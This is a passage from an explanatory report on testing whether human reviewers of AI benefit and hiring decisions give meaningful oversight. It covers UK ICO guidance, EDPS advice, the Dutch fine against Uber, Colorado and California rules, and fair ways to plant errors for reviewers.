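The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping exercises", in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this means giving reviewers false information after they disagree with the AI, perhaps to see whether they back down. The ICO may instead mean showing reviewers something misleading to see whether they disagree, which would be planting an error. Because the wording is unclear and the ICO lists the exercise as an option to consider, this suggestion would be a weak justification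 for a testing programme.

The firmer expectations in the ICO's toolkit better match the diagnosis above. It expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload, adequate training, and enough independence to influence senior managers. Organisations should log each override with its reasons, and document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate for their tests.

The quality of human review determines whether a decision legally counts as automated. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a section of the Data Protection Act, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". That section covers law enforcement, but the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* describes the same test in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the general data protection law. The current rules took effect on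 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

The phrase "in the taking of the decision" means that a spot audit can only supplement human review of each decision, not replace it. Re-reviewing a file weeks after the award took effect can test whether a person was really involved, but it can't supply involvement that was missing. If the benefits office let the AI system decide all 20,000 claims and had people re-review 400 of them afterwards, all 20,000 decisions would still be solely automated.

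The ICO has drafted detailed guidance on the new rules. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft emphasizes that human involvement must be active and not tokenistic. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the responses were to inform the final version, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. An office should check for the final version before relying on details of the draft.

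Many organisations may already lack meaningful human involvement in their decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement it inconsistently. The ICO also spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. If an audit showed that recruiters never open the applications, an employer could no longer assume that a recruiter's click counts as involvement.

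### The EU and the Uber fine

An office can use the EDPS paper as advice but not as a statement of what the law requires, because the paper offers no legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how much people depend on a system's output. It also suggests "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies, to keep people alert and to collect data on their attention over time. Its main example of a checkpoint is the projection of fake threats at airports.

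The EDPS is more cautious about sampling, where people review only some of a system's decisions. An error may cause harm before anyone finds it, and people whose cases aren't sampled may never learn that the decision was wrong. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, using the findings to improve the system and the training, and being open about the method. These recommendations are also sensible for auditing reviewers.

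In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for making automated decisions about its drivers. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated in the case and explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that it began with a 2020 complaint from a human rights association representing more than 170 drivers. Uber had deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money on the platform.

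The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so the fine doesn't settle how much review is enough when a person does approve each decision. Uber disputes the finding. A spokesperson said its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*), and the company has appealed (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). A policy shows only what a company intended, so to prove that people really reviewed its decisions, a company needs records of what they read and how often they caught an error.

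Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include ones that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not mention planted errors. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date the requirement would start to apply to such systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest, so an office should check the current consolidated text for the date.

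### Colorado and California

Colorado has come closest to defining rubber-stamping in law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027, defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

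People who receive an adverse decision that an AI system materially influenced can ask for such a review, which the organisation must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The law covers decisions about public benefits, but it applies to those "doing business in Colorado", so a public agency would need legal advice on whether it is included. Organisations must keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision, which is a good reason to keep audit results for as long.

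The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the rules on hiring. If an AI system scores or ranks a candidate and the employer sees the result before deciding, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker had enough time, expertise and authority, and independently reviewed substantial information besides the AI's output. When a rejected candidate asks for a human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days, without help from AI.

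Employers can also offer as evidence a decision that departed from the AI's output. Like an override count, this is weak evidence of careful review, and collecting it may encourage reviewers to override defensively. Results from planted errors and correct control files would be more convincing because they show whether reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. To prove what happened in one candidate's case, the employer would still need that file's log.

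As of 3 December 2026, the rules were adopted but not yet final. A court had paused enforcement of the law until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, work more like Britain's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that human involvement can take a system outside the rules, but only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers approve everything unread may therefore have been using automated decision-making without giving the required notices.

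### Testing reviewers fairly

Planted errors work only if reviewers don't know which files are tests, but the programme itself doesn't have to be secret. The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, roughly how often, who sees the scores and what can happen to someone who scores low. The Danish audit letters suggest that such a warning can improve behaviour by itself. Reviewers who have been warned are also less likely to feel tricked at the debrief.

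Notifying workers about monitoring matters a good deal in European human rights law. *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned an employer that monitored a worker's private messages. The European Court of Human Rights said national courts should consider, among other things, whether the employer gave notice, how intrusive the monitoring was, whether the employer had a legitimate reason for it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

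Planting five errors a month is easier to justify than most forms of monitoring because it takes about 90 minutes of a reviewer's time and tests only the work the office pays for. Recording every keystroke or filming reviewers' faces would be much harder to justify, since the office can already answer the main question from the log of opened documents. The office should also limit who can see individual scores, delete them when they are no longer needed, and let reviewers challenge a planted answer before it counts.

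Completely secret tests need a stronger reason, such as evidence that a particular reviewer is taking bribes to approve claims. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras at a supermarket whose manager had discovered large stock losses and suspected theft. Wanting to check in general that reviewers are paying attention is not a comparable reason, and an announced programme would be enough for that.

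The office should consult staff or their union before the first test. In Germany, works councils have a legal right to a say in technical systems that monitor employees' performance or behaviour. Consultation is useful even where the law doesn't require it, because reviewers know which quotas are impossible and which planted errors would be unfair. They can also negotiate limits, such as a rule that nobody faces discipline over a single month's score. The EDPS similarly recommends involving workers' representatives in designing systems that manage work.

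Claimants need protection too, and most will never know that the office used their file in a test. An extra reader sees 600 real claims a month under the programme, and payslips can reveal a health condition or a debt. Auditors and blind readers should have the same duty of confidentiality as reviewers, and the office's privacy notice should mention quality checks. When the auditor copies a real claim to make a planted file, the auditor must remove names, addresses, account numbers and unusual details that a colleague might recognize.

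If the office alters live claims instead of using prepared files, it should leave out urgent ones, such as those from claimants facing eviction, and set a deadline for releasing the correct award, perhaps the end of the same working day. If a planted error reaches a claimant, the office should tell them what happened, correct the award and compensate them for any loss.
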